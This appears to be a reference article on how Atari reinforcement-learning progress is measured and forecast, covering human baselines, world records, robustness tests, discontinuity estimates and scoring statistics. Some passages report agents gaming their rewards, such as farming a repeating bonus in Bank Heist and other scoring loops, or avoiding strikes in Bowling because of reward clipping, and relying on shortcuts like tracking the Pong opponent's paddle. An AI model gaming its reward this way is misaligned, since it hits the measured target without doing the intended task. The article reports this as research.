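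Gato, the paper's main agent, also learned to control robots and handle text, and it beat the average human in only 23 Atari games. The team takes the gap between Gato and the Atari specialist as a sign that a larger Gato might do better. That is plausible, but the two also differed in how much of their training was on Atari, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Is there a scaling law for Atari?

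A scaling law is a formula that predicts performance from a quantity such as the amount of data or the number of weights. Researchers have fitted scaling laws to language models, and Dorner explains that the performance of these models follows a power law in the number of weights. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the result by another fixed factor.

None of the Atari results above establishes a law of this kind. Dorner's curves track progress over calendar time, as researchers replaced one algorithm with another, so they can't predict how much a given agent would gain from more frames. The mixture-of-experts results show improvement with network size, but over a limited range and only for some designs.

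MEME's scores show why a scaling law for the median would be of limited use. Its median rose from 848% at 200 million frames to 1,185% at a billion, a 1.4-fold increase for five times as many frames. If the median followed a power law, it would grow as the number of frames to the power 0.21, but two points can't show whether the curve has that shape. Individual games also differ widely. The same calculation gives an exponent of about 0.07 for Breakout, 0.9 for Montezuma's Revenge and a negative value for Beam Rider. Breakout can't follow its curve for long because it is already within 33 points of its maximum. A curve fitted to Montezuma's Revenge before the agent found its first key would have predicted a score of zero for any number of frames.

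## How much does a human-level Atari score prove?

A human-normalised score of 100% means an agent matched a games tester who had practised for about two hours. In a typical game, the world record is about 44 times as far above random play as the tester's score. Matching the tester also doesn't show that an agent understands the game. In a 2025 study, agents that played well often did much worse when the researchers made the game easier.

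### The reference player

The human player in the *Nature* paper was a professional games tester. After about two hours of practice on a game, the tester played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each, without sound, pausing or saving. The human score is the average over those episodes.

Later papers use different names for this baseline. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* calls it "professional-human". Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call it a beginner baseline, and Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, calls it the human average. "Beginner" better reflects how much the tester had practiced, although the tester was a professional.

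The table compares the tester with the world records that Toromanoff and colleagues collected in July 2019, mostly from Twin Galaxies, a website that tracks video game records. On the percentage scale, random play is 0% and the record is 100%. MEME's scores were measured after a billion frames without sticky actions.

| Game | Human tester | World record | Tester, % of record | MEME | MEME, % of record |
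|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | −4,337 | −3,272 | 92% | −3,273 | 100% |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 114,000 | 5.9% | 46,735 | 41% |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 864 | 3.4% | 831 | 96% |
| H.E.R.O. | 30,826 | 1,000,000 | 3.0% | 199,881 | 20% |
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 999,999 | 1.7% | 51,870 | 5% |
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 454,830 | 0.9% | 526,240 | 116% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 1,219,200 | 0.4% | 12,437 | 1% |

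MEME beats the human tester in all seven games, but the usual human-normalised score is a poor guide to how well it plays them. In Skiing that score is only 108%, yet MEME's time is one hundredth of a second away from the record. In Montezuma's Revenge the normalised score is 262%, but MEME's points are only about 1% of the record. GowU scored 196,312 points in that game, which is still only 16% of the record.

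### Rainbow-IQN against the world records

Toromanoff and colleagues argue that papers claiming superhuman play should compare agents with the best human players. They also propose SABER, a standard set of test rules. It adopts Machado and colleagues' rules, including sticky actions, a choice among all 18 actions in every game, and scores averaged over 100 training episodes. The main change is that episodes have no practical time limit, though an episode ends if the agent goes five minutes without a reward.

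"Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?" compares Rainbow with an agent it introduces, Rainbow-IQN, which has a more flexible way of predicting the range of possible total rewards. After 200 million frames, Rainbow-IQN's median score over 58 games was 3.1% of the world record, compared with 2.8% for Rainbow. Rainbow-IQN beat the record in four games and Rainbow in three. Most games had only one training run per agent, so the small difference between the medians is uncertain.

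Rainbow-IQN's median of 3.1% is consistent with earlier claims of human-level play, because the tester's own median on this scale is about 2.3%. Rainbow-IQN can be slightly better than the tester on a typical game and still be far behind the best players.

Some of the shortfall comes from how these agents learn. In Bowling, reward clipping makes a strike worth no more than a single pin, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. In River Raid, the player can shoot a fuel tank for points or fly over it to refuel. The agent shot the tanks and soon ran out of fuel, whereas a person would probably recognise that they were for refuelling.

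### How many records have agents passed?

Fan extended the list of records to all 57 of the usual games. On this scale, Agent57 has a mean of 126%, and GDI-H3, a 2021 agent that Fan helped to develop, has 154%. But the GDI-H3 paper reports that the agent passed the record in only 22 of the 57 games, after 200 million frames, so a few very high scores must have raised its mean. In 2023, the LBC paper reported that its agent passed the record in 24 games, after a billion frames.

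Such counts are hard to interpret. The records in Seaquest (999,999) and Pong (21) seem to be the maximum scores, so an agent can equal them but not beat them. MEME also falls short of the record in Skiing despite playing almost perfectly.

Fan adds that a superhuman agent should learn as fast as people do. He estimates that Agent57's training was the equivalent of 52.7 years of continuous play on a single game. This is a fair objection to calling the agent a better learner than a person, but it doesn't change how well the trained agent plays.

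### Time limits and scoring loops

A good agent never loses in Atlantis, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, and it gets about six times as many points in 30 minutes as in five. If a paper compares an agent's 30-minute game with a person's five-minute game, much of the agent's lead may come from the extra time. Toromanoff and colleagues also note that several agents have almost the same score in Atlantis because they all reached the time limit, so the small differences between their scores mean little.

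Removing the limit solves this problem, but if an agent is skilled enough to stay alive indefinitely, its final score then depends only on when the researchers stop the game. Rainbow-IQN was still scoring in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids after 100 hours, while people set their records in several hours of play. These games account for three of Rainbow-IQN's four wins over the world record.

An agent can also raise its score by repeating a loop that earns points, without playing any better. In Bank Heist, a bonus reappears whenever the player changes level, and Rainbow-IQN learned to spend its games collecting it repeatedly. The loop earns more points the longer the game lasts, but it also kept the agent from learning a better strategy. Toromanoff and colleagues found similar loops in Kangaroo, Krull, Tutankham and Elevator Action.

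### What happens when the game changes

Nearly all Atari papers test an agent on the same game it trained on, so a high score can come from a shortcut that works only in that version of the game. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. An agent can therefore estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, and research has found that agents rely on this cue.

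Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for such shortcuts by making games easier. Their software, HackAtari, creates more than 200 variations of 33 games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels toward the agent. Other variations stop the cars in Freeway, line up the ice floes in Frostbite and keep them in place, or remove the dangerous monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo. Some change only colours, or move the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels.

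The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames with sticky actions and had no practice on the variations. Across 17 games, every type of agent scored lower on the variations. IMPALA, a DeepMind agent with a larger network than DQN's, was the best of the standard agents, and its average score on the variations was still above the human baseline. But in a comparison of 15 games with one variation each, IMPALA lost more than half of its score on 10 of them, and the other standard agents, including DQN and PPO, lost more.

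Agents that receive a list of the objects on the screen instead of its pixels coped well with colour changes, but most still did badly when the gameplay changed. The most robust of them, which chose its moves with decision trees, lost about 20% overall.

Blüml and colleagues also recruited people online to play the same 15 games. (They give the number as 128 in one place and 134 in another.) Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, then played the variation for 15. Average scores rose with the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player constantly, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. Even in Ms. Pac-Man, the agents' scores fell more than people's did.

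Two features of the study probably make the gap look wider than it is. The team chose the 15 games partly because most agents did badly on the variations, so the results don't show how often agents fail after an arbitrary change. People could also learn during their 15 minutes on the variation, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The participants had played for only about half an hour before that, so some of their improvement may reflect practice.

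Defenders of the agents can also reply that nobody trained the agents on these variants. If the opponent's paddle always shows where the ball is, following the paddle is a good way to win, and the rewards don't discourage it. People bring years of experience with moving objects, roads and other games, while the agent has seen only one game. Training on many variations might well remove the shortcuts.

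This reply successfully defends the learning method, which found a good policy for the game it was given. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the trained agent understands Pong as a person does, because a player who tracked the ball wouldn't need the opponent to move. A human-level score is good evidence of skill at one fixed version of a game, but weak evidence of skill at the game in general.

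### Language models as players

Unlike deep Q-networks, general-purpose language models that accept images can often describe an Atari game and its aim without any training on it, but they play badly.

Waytowich, White and colleagues (2024), in *Atari-GPT*, ran an early test on seven games, including Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders. Each model received the current screen and the two before it, along with a description of the controls, and chose an action that lasted eight frames. The game paused until the model responded, which took two to seven seconds. Across 1,000 decisions, GPT-4o averaged 23.2% of the human score, GPT-4V Turbo 18.4%, Claude 3 Haiku 12.4% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8.5%.

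These percentages overstate how well the models played. The raw scores show that Waytowich and colleagues mostly divided a model's score by the human's without first subtracting random play's score. Random play would get about 12% by the same calculation, so only the first two models clearly beat it. With the usual formula, GPT-4o's average is about 12.5%.

Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, had GPT-4o play the seven hard games with sparse rewards, using a prompt that listed only the available actions. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, −158 in Pitfall! and −1,000 in Private Eye. In Montezuma's Revenge, it correctly identified the key as the goal but couldn't time the jumps needed to reach it. Its best score relative to the human tester's was in Freeway, where it got 21 points and the tester got 29.6. But a program that always took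 the same action also scored 21.0 there in the 2012 tests, so that score requires little skill.

The newest test is Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AtariBench*, which covers 20 fast games with frequent or easily understood rewards. The models include Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They receive instructions for the game, recent screens, and a text message whenever they gain points or lose a life. They can plan up to ten actions at a time, and the game pauses while they think. Each run lasts 30 seconds by the team's count, without sticky actions, and each model plays every game ten times. (The team counts 30 frames as a second, so this may be only 15 seconds at the console's normal speed.)

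Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did best on average, and random play was near the bottom. But Fu and colleagues found publicly available agents for 16 of the games, each trained only on the game it played, and these agents came first in 14. The team didn't compare the models with human players, so the results can't show how close the models are to human level.

The models had the most difficulty judging motion. The team asked them multiple-choice questions about short sequences of screens, such as whether a fish was moving left or right. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered every question about what was on the screen, but only 60% to 69% of those about motion, depending on how long it was set to think, and more thinking didn't reliably help. In one Breakout game, the model described the ball as moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, then moved the paddle right five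 times.

Nobody appears to have published Atari scores for the models that followed, such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. They may do considerably better. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists scores of 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30% for Claude Opus 5 and 81% for Claude Fable 5.2. Those games don't require quick reactions, so they are only a rough guide to Atari. AtariBench provides more direct evidence. Its team used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the other models' mistakes, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 93% of the motion questions correctly, compared with 74% for the best model that played.

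## Were the jumps breaks from the trend, and did anyone foresee them?

The best average score in Montezuma's Revenge rose from 58,175 in 2018 to 666,474 in 2019. The new record came anywhere from less than two years to about 350 years ahead of trend, depending on which earlier agents one includes and whether one measures gains in points or in multiples. One forecaster correctly predicted the median score across all games but was wrong about the score on this one.

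### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research project on how AI may develop, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress arrived at once. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the formula:

discontinuity = (new record − last record) / earlier progress per year − years since the last record

Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress before that averaged two units a year. A new record of 800 adds 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If progress is exponential, the same calculation applies to the logarithms of the records.

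The subtraction at the end matters for a game with long plateaus, because if a record stays flat for a century and then returns to its old trend in one step, the discontinuity is zero.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least 100. It doesn't rate a record with fewer than two earlier data points, since there is no trend to compare it with. It also asks whether a discontinuity is *robust*, meaning that a researcher judges it a clear departure from an established trend. A record that departs from a line drawn through a few scattered points doesn't count as robust.

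How far a jump departs from the earlier trend also depends, sometimes greatly, on what shape that trend is assumed to have. AI Impacts treats a trend as linear unless it curves upward, and leans toward exponential in unclear cases. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) puts the nineteenth-century steamship *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fits the earlier data better.

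AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found at least one substantial discontinuity in 20 of them and a large one in 15. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust, among them the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons. These figures overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain them. Two of the trends were in AI, and neither jumped ten years ahead of its earlier course. The ratings of the best chess programs rose without such a break from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to deep learning, wasn't ten years ahead of the trend in the previous two years of contest results.

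### The record in Montezuma's Revenge

The table gives average scores from the papers that introduced each agent, except for the 11,500, which *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports for the best agents with novelty bonuses up to that time. DQN and the version of Go-Explore without domain knowledge set no overall record but are included for comparison.

| Year | Agent | Average score | Special help |
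|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Best linear learner | 10.7 | hand-made features |
| 2012 | Contingency-aware learner | 259 | hand-made features |
| 2015 | DQN | 0 | none |
| 2016 | Blob-PROST | 778 | hand-made features |
| 2016 | Double DQN with pseudo-counts | 3,439 | none |
| 2018 | Video agent | 58,175 | videos of human play |
| 2018 | Best agents with novelty bonuses | about 11,500 | none |
| 2019 | Go-Explore | 43,763 | restored states |
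| 2019 | Go-Explore with domain knowledge | 666,474 | restored states, hand-made cells |
| 2020 | Go-Explore that plays its way back to cells | about 98,000 | hand-made cells |

The last row comes from *First return, then explore* (2020), the preprint of the 2021 Go-Explore paper.

The agents played under different test rules, so their scores are only roughly comparable. The table leaves out Salimans and Chen's agent, whose 74,500 points came from one learned route. It also leaves out DQfD and Ape-X DQfD, two other agents that learned from human recordings. Including their scores could change the size of the 2018 jump.

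### How far ahead of trend was the 2019 record?

The following calculation is original to this reference. It applies AI Impacts' formula to the highest average score in each year, using the years 2012 to 2018 to measure the earlier rate of progress.

With all methods included, the record rose from 259 to 58,175 in those six years, or by about 9,650 points a year. One year later, Go-Explore added 608,299 points, equal to 63 years of growth at that rate, so the discontinuity is 62 years. On a logarithmic scale, the discontinuity is only 1.7 years, because the record had been multiplying by about 2.5 each year and Go-Explore multiplied it by 11.5, equal to 2.7 years of growth.

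| Agents that count | Records compared | Linear trend | Exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58,175 to 666,474 | 62 years | 1.7 years |
| No demonstrations | 11,500 to 666,474 | 349 years | 5.4 years |
| No demonstrations or hand-made cells | 11,500 to 43,763 | 16 years | 1.1 years |
| No demonstrations or restored states, 2019 | no new record | none | none |
| No demonstrations or restored states, 2020 | 11,500 to 98,000 | 44 years | 1.4 years |

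Excluding agents that used demonstrations makes the jump larger, because it removes the video agent's high score from the year before. Also excluding agents that restored states removes the 2019 jump, though a smaller one, which depends on hand-made cells, appears in 2020. Among agents without any of this help, there was no jump: MEME's 12,437 points in 2022 were only 8% above the best average of 2018.

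The records curve steeply upward, so AI Impacts' rules favour the exponential trend, and none of the results in that column reaches ten years. With all methods included, the record grew 13-fold between 2012 and 2016, 17-fold between 2016 and 2018, and 11-fold in 2019. By this measure, Go-Explore was the latest of three increases of similar size, although it took one year instead of two or four.

But a jump would have to be almost impossibly large to break from the exponential trend. Go-Explore would have had to average about 1.2 billion points to be ten years ahead of it. The trend is this steep partly because the earlier records were also jumps, so each jump makes the next one look more normal.

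The series is also very short, and it starts near zero. Starting from the 0.3 that random play scored in the 2012 tests, instead of from 259, cuts the exponential result for all methods from 1.7 years to 0.2. An exponential trend can't be calculated from DQN's score of 0, because no growth rate leads from zero to a positive score. A linear trend through two zeros, such as the 2012 planner's and DQN's, has a slope of zero, so even one key worth 100 points would be an infinite discontinuity. The linear results also depend heavily on the period used to set the trend. Using the rate from 2016 to 2018 reduces the 62 years to 21.

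None of these jumps could reasonably pass AI Impacts' test of robustness. The three earlier records are too few, and fit a line too badly, to show that Go-Explore broke an established trend.

### Steady progress behind a sudden score

Points also exaggerate how much better Go-Explore played than earlier agents. Its best version learned from demonstrations that scored only 35,200 to 51,900 points, less than the video agent's average. But the demonstrations all completed the third level, and every later level is nearly identical to it, so a network that could finish the third level could usually finish more. Ecoffet and colleagues report that the trained networks completed 49.7 levels on average.

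In many games the agent was still alive when it reached the limit of 400,000 frames, so its average score depended partly on that limit. Without the limit, its best game lasted 28.7 hours at normal speed. The emulator also distorts scores, because the game's score display rolls over at one million and the ALE treats this as a loss of a million points. *First return, then explore* corrects this, and reports that Go-Explore can then substantially beat the human world record of 1.2 million.

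*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a similar effect in the speed of travel across the Atlantic. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners and improved every year, but they could not affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two pilots managed this in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, so years of gradual improvement in aeroplanes appeared in the record as a single jump.

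Montezuma's Revenge has several thresholds like this, from the first key to the end of the third level.

Grace adds that people could have foreseen some of these jumps by watching the right quantity. A ballistic missile has to fly extremely fast to cross an ocean. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could therefore have predicted that the speed record for delivering weapons would jump once rockets had the range.

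For Montezuma's Revenge, a forecaster could usefully have tracked the number of rooms an agent visits, which *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* recommends as a measure of exploration. That number rose from two to 15 in 2016 and reached 21 in one run in 2018. By then, the forecaster could have concluded that agents would soon complete the first level regularly. It would have been much harder to guess that the next advance would come from restoring saved game states, or that it would take agents through dozens of levels.

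### Do other benchmarks jump as well?

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) looked for such patterns in computer vision and language processing. It used record scores from Papers With Code, a public collection of benchmark results, and kept every series with at least five records over at least a year, which left 1,079 series from 654 benchmarks. A program then sorted the curves into three groups by shape.

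The largest group, with 460 series, resembles continuous growth. Another 378 rose early and then levelled off. The remaining 241, or 22%, resemble what Ott and colleagues call stagnation followed by a burst, a pattern also seen in scores on Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers conclude that progress on benchmarks is hard to predict and prone to unexpected bursts.

The 22% doesn't measure how often AI makes a large leap. The program rescaled every series to run from 0 to 1, so a rise from 90% to 91% accuracy can have the same shape as a rise from 10% to 90%. It also had to put every curve in one of the three groups, even if none fitted well. Ott and colleagues also estimate, from a sample of papers, that Papers With Code includes only about a third of record results. If a benchmark improved in four steps and the collection lacks the middle two, the remaining points can look like a burst.

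Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied the size of improvements instead of the shape of curves. They began with speedrunning, in which people try to finish a video game as fast as possible, because it has long series of dated records. In 25 speedrunning categories with 1,731 records, the typical improvement shrank steadily as records accumulated. They then fitted a similar model to machine-learning benchmarks:

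log(size of improvement number t) = α + β × log(t) + random error

The size of an improvement is the change in the log-odds of an error, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the error rate. Cutting the error rate from 50% to 27% is an improvement of about one unit. The estimate for β is −0.57, so the tenth improvement on a benchmark is typically about a quarter as large as the first.

The random error is large. About 95% of improvements should fall within a range whose largest value is some 50 times its smallest. About 2% should be more than seven times the typical size, which Erdil and Sevilla summarise as a tenfold improvement about once in 50. When they used the model to predict the latest improvement on 254 benchmarks, its average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no change.

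Under the model, very large jumps are therefore rare but not astonishing, and we should expect several in a field with hundreds of benchmarks. The model doesn't cover Atari directly, because Erdil and Sevilla used only measures that run from 0% to 100%, and most game scores have no such limits. They also left sudden changes in the rate of progress to later work, because too few of their series contained one.

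### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, publicly tested whether Atari progress was predictable. In the spring of 2016 he drew a straight line and an exponential curve through the best median scores so far, and used them to forecast a median of about 190% to 250% by the end of the year. DeepMind then reported two new results, one near the bottom of that range and one near the top.

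For 2017, Brundage gave an 80% chance that the best median would be between 300% and 500%, and a 60% chance that it would be above 400%. Both forecasts were correct, because Ape-X reached a median of 434%. But they set no limit on computation. If they had covered only agents with resources like those of 2016, both would have been wrong, because the best median he could find for such agents was Rainbow's 223%.

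Brundage also gave a 70% chance that an agent would reach at least 120% of the human tester's score in Montezuma's Revenge, or about 5,240 points, during 2017. This seemed reasonable at the time, because the pseudo-count agent had averaged 79% of the tester's score and its best run consistently reached 6,600 points. That run had already passed the target in 2016, but Brundage's forecast was about average scores. No agent's average reached the target by the end of 2017, so the forecast was wrong.

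The jump came a year later, in 2018, when the video agent averaged more than 13 times the tester's score and random network distillation, which used no demonstrations, averaged more than twice the tester's score. Brundage was right that the human level was within reach, but he had the year wrong and greatly underestimated how far the next methods would exceed that level.

The Brier score measures the error of such forecasts as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The 80% forecast for the median gets 0.04, and the 70% forecast for Montezuma's Revenge gets 0.49. Always answering 50% would get 0.25. Two forecasts are far too few to judge a method, but it is plausible that the median is easier to forecast than a single hard-exploration game. The median moves only when games near the middle improve, and there are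 usually several such games at any time, so faster progress on one may offset delays on another, which can't happen when the forecast is for one game.

### The 2016 expert survey and Agent57

In 2016 AI Impacts surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about when AI would be able to do various tasks, including outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The survey counted a task as *feasible* when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

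The median answer gave a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. Each researcher answered only some of the questions, so these figures rest on very few people. Nineteen estimated when the chance would reach a certain level, and 20 others estimated the chance within a certain number of years. Both groups gave a 50% chance within ten years, but they disagreed sharply about longer periods. One group gave a 90% chance within 15 years, while the other gave 60% within 20 years.

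DeepMind announced Agent57 less than four years after the survey. In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) compared Agent57 with the survey's task description and concluded that it more likely than not showed the task was feasible. She accepted that the human baseline for at least 49 of the games came from a professional tester, though apparently not a top player, and she saw no sign of game-specific knowledge.

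Grace had more trouble with the words "all Atari games", since Agent57 played 57 out of several hundred. She argued that Bellemare and colleagues had drawn 50 of the usual games at random in 2012, from a list of games that met a few basic conditions, so success on them should carry over to the rest. Her argument is weaker because researchers then spent eight years developing methods on that same sample. Grace acknowledged that a different sample might have needed different methods, but doubted that a well-resourced lab would take more than a year to adapt.

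If Agent57 does count, the task became feasible before the date by which the researchers gave it a 10% chance. That is weak evidence that they were too cautious, because they made forecasts for 32 tasks, and a few should arrive that early even if the estimates were good. Grace wanted to see more results before drawing conclusions.

The question was also hard to forecast because it depended entirely on whichever game took longest, so even a median score as high as MuZero's didn't settle it. The survey's example of a difficult game was Frostbite, where Agent57 eventually scored more than 100 times the human average. Skiing took longest, which suggests that even a well-informed forecaster in 2016 might have watched the wrong game.

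### Yudkowsky and Christiano on EfficientZero

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both research the risks of advanced AI, argued over whether EfficientZero was a break from the trend. Christiano expects AI to improve fairly steadily on its way to transforming the economy. Yudkowsky thinks a new idea could produce a sudden leap, and he suggested that EfficientZero contradicted Christiano's view if its results held up.

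The agent's median score after 100,000 decisions was almost three times the previous best on that test. Yudkowsky didn't base his argument on this ratio, because tripling a game score has no clear meaning. He wanted to know how many more frames the earlier agents would need to catch up. The writer Gwern guessed that the version of MuZero that retrains on old games would need about four times as many frames.

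Christiano replied that a fourfold gain was unremarkable given earlier progress. He roughly estimated that MuZero was twice as efficient as the previous year's best agent, which was perhaps four times as efficient as its own predecessor. Successive gains of four, two and four times show no obvious break from the trend. But he suspected that EfficientZero's true gain was more than fourfold, which might make it surprising.

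Christiano also argued that few people had tried hard to do well on this test. MuZero's designers hadn't aimed at it, and the best result before EfficientZero came from a small academic group. That group's agent was good at predicting its own future states but didn't plan ahead, while MuZero planned ahead but got less training signal from each frame. Combining the two approaches was fairly obvious but took a lot of engineering. Christiano said he would have been more surprised by EfficientZero's result if DeepMind had already made a serious attempt and failed.

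He counted only about eight games in which EfficientZero's gain was both large and clearly faster than the previous step. He guessed that its designers had paid special attention to a few games that strongly influence the mean and median. He didn't think this made the advance small, but it makes the aggregate score a poor guide to how widely the agent had improved.

Yudkowsky's best reply is to accept that the area was neglected. If researchers left an obvious combination untried for two years, even though DeepMind had put real work into Atari with Agent57 and MuZero, they might do the same with the last step toward far more powerful AI. On this view, the small number of people working on the problem is no reason to dismiss the jump, because a dangerous jump could happen under the same conditions.

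Christiano agreed that his position depends on many people doing the decisive work. He expects this because anything close to transforming the economy would attract enormous investment, whereas playing Atari after two hours of practice has almost no commercial value. He said that an event he would have given a 10% chance counts little against him unless his opponent had given it a higher chance in advance, and he offered to bet on future results. Yudkowsky replied that, in his view, most of the future isn't very predictable.

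Dorner estimates that sample efficiency doubles every 10 to 18 months. At that rate, a fourfold gain is worth roughly 20 to 36 months of progress. The previous best result was about a year old, so EfficientZero came between eight months and two years early. A tenfold gain would put it roughly two to four years early. This supports Christiano's claim that the step was modest by historical standards. But if efficiency doubles every year, a jump worth ten years of progress is roughly a thousandfold gain, and much smaller jumps could still surprise people.

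Christiano's explanation from effort is harder to test, because it depends on how one defines a field. In 2021 many groups worked on Atari games, but few worked on learning them from 100,000 decisions. Montezuma's Revenge fits his explanation less well. By 2018 it was a standard test for exploration methods and many groups were working on it, yet five people at Uber raised the record more than elevenfold with Go-Explore. He could reply that exploration research was still tiny by commercial standards, and that Go-Explore used restored states and hand-made cells, which most competitors had done without. But to predict the next jump from the theory, someone would have to say beforehand which field counts as crowded and which kinds of help are allowed.

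## Do trends for single games or for the whole set show progress better?

Suppose an agent plays five games and scores 5%, 50%, 100%, 200% and 2,000% of human level. One new version raises the worst score from 5% to 90%. Another doubles the best score to 4,000%. The table shows how each version changes the mean, the median and the capped mean (which counts scores above 100% as 100%).

| Version | Mean | Median | Capped mean |
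|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 471% | 100% | 71% |
| Worst game raised to 90% | 488% | 100% | 88% |
| Best game doubled | 871% | 100% | 71% |

On a chart, the median would show neither change. The mean would make the second change look more than 20 times as large as the first, while the capped mean would show only the first.

For Atari, a summary of the whole set of games better shows whether learning methods are improving in general, but only alongside a second number for the weakest games. Trends for single games better show what caused an improvement and what agents still can't do.

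### What each summary leaves out

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues summarize the same scores over 57 games in several ways. One is the 5th percentile, the score that an agent falls below in about 5% of the games.

| Summary | MuZero | R2D2, adjustable discount factor | Never Give Up | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662% | 5,462% | 3,422% | 4,766% |
| Median | 2,382% | 2,358% | 1,360% | 1,933% |
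| Capped mean | 89.9% | 96.9% | 95.1% | 100% |
| Games above human level | 51 | 54 | 51 | 57 |
| 5th percentile | 0.03% | 93.3% | 64.1% | 116.7% |

MuZero comes first by the mean and the median and last by the capped mean and the 5th percentile.

MuZero has the highest mean score because of one game, Beam Rider. Its score of 27,469% there adds 482 percentage points to its mean. If it had only matched the human tester in that game, its mean would be about 5,182%, and R2D2 would have the highest.

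The median avoids this problem, but an agent could score zero in 28 of the 57 games and still have a high median.

The capped mean can rise only when scores improve on games below human level. Agent57 reached the maximum of 100% in 2020, so the capped mean can't record any later improvement in final scores. Measuring against world records instead of the human tester's scores would let the mean show further progress.

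The number of games above human level is easy to understand, but it counts 99% of human level as the same failure as 0%. MuZero and Never Give Up each beat the human tester in 51 games. Their capped means imply that in the other six games, MuZero averaged about 4% of human level and Never Give Up about 53%.

The 5th percentile shows such failures, but it depends on very few games. With 57 games, it falls between the third- and fourth-worst scores, so an agent could fail completely in two games without affecting it, and a lucky run in one other game could change it a lot.

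### How certain is an average?

All these summaries also depend on luck in training. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that most papers train an agent only three to ten times per game and report one number with no margin of error. More runs take a lot of computing time, since training an agent just five times on each of 50 games takes more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

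To measure the effect of luck, the team trained each of five agents 100 times on each of the 26 games in the test limited to 100,000 decisions. They then drew small sets of runs, treated each set as a separate paper's results, and compared the medians. The medians varied too much to rank the agents reliably. Of two retuned versions of Rainbow, DER had the lower published median but was probably the better agent. Two experiments with the same agent could differ by 20% even with 100 runs each.

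The median is also biased when there are few runs. For an agent called SPR, the expected median changed by about three percentage points between five runs and 100, which is over a third of SPR's average lead over DrQ, a rival agent.

Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average score of the middle half of runs, pooled across all games. Suppose the agent in the five-game example has four identical runs per game. Its IQM is 115%. This rises to 127% if its score on the worst game improves to 90%, but stays at 115% if its score on the best game doubles. Because the IQM averages half of all runs, detecting a given improvement takes far fewer runs with the IQM than with the median.

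But the IQM can also hide failures. If the worst game improved from 5% to 45%, it would still be in the lowest quarter, which the IQM leaves out, so the IQM would stay at 115%. The IQM would also leave out MuZero's six failures, about a tenth of its games. The team therefore also recommends the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which runs fall short of 100%. In the five-game example it is 29 points, which is 100% minus the capped mean.

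Researchers add a margin of error with a method called the *stratified bootstrap*. For each game, a program draws as many runs as the researchers made, at random and with repeats, and computes the summary from them. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* repeats the process 50,000 times on 168 runs, three for each of 56 games. According to Agarwal and colleagues, intervals from only three runs per game tend to be too narrow, so that paper's margins are probably somewhat too narrow as well.

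Several reported gains looked weaker when Agarwal and colleagues re-analysed them. CURL, an agent for the 100,000-decision test, had appeared to beat DER, but CURL's reported score was the best it reached during training, not its score at the end. When they scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL. This difference in scoring also accounted for much of the reported advantage of another agent, SUNRISE.

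They found similar problems at 200 million frames, on 55 games with sticky actions. C51 had a reputation for being much better than DQN, but its margin of error overlapped considerably with that of DQN trained with a newer optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights). M-IQN's margin also overlapped with that of a simplified Rainbow, although its designers had claimed a higher median. These overlaps show that the published scores were weak evidence for a ranking, but they don't prove that any two agents are equally good, and M-IQN had only three runs per game.

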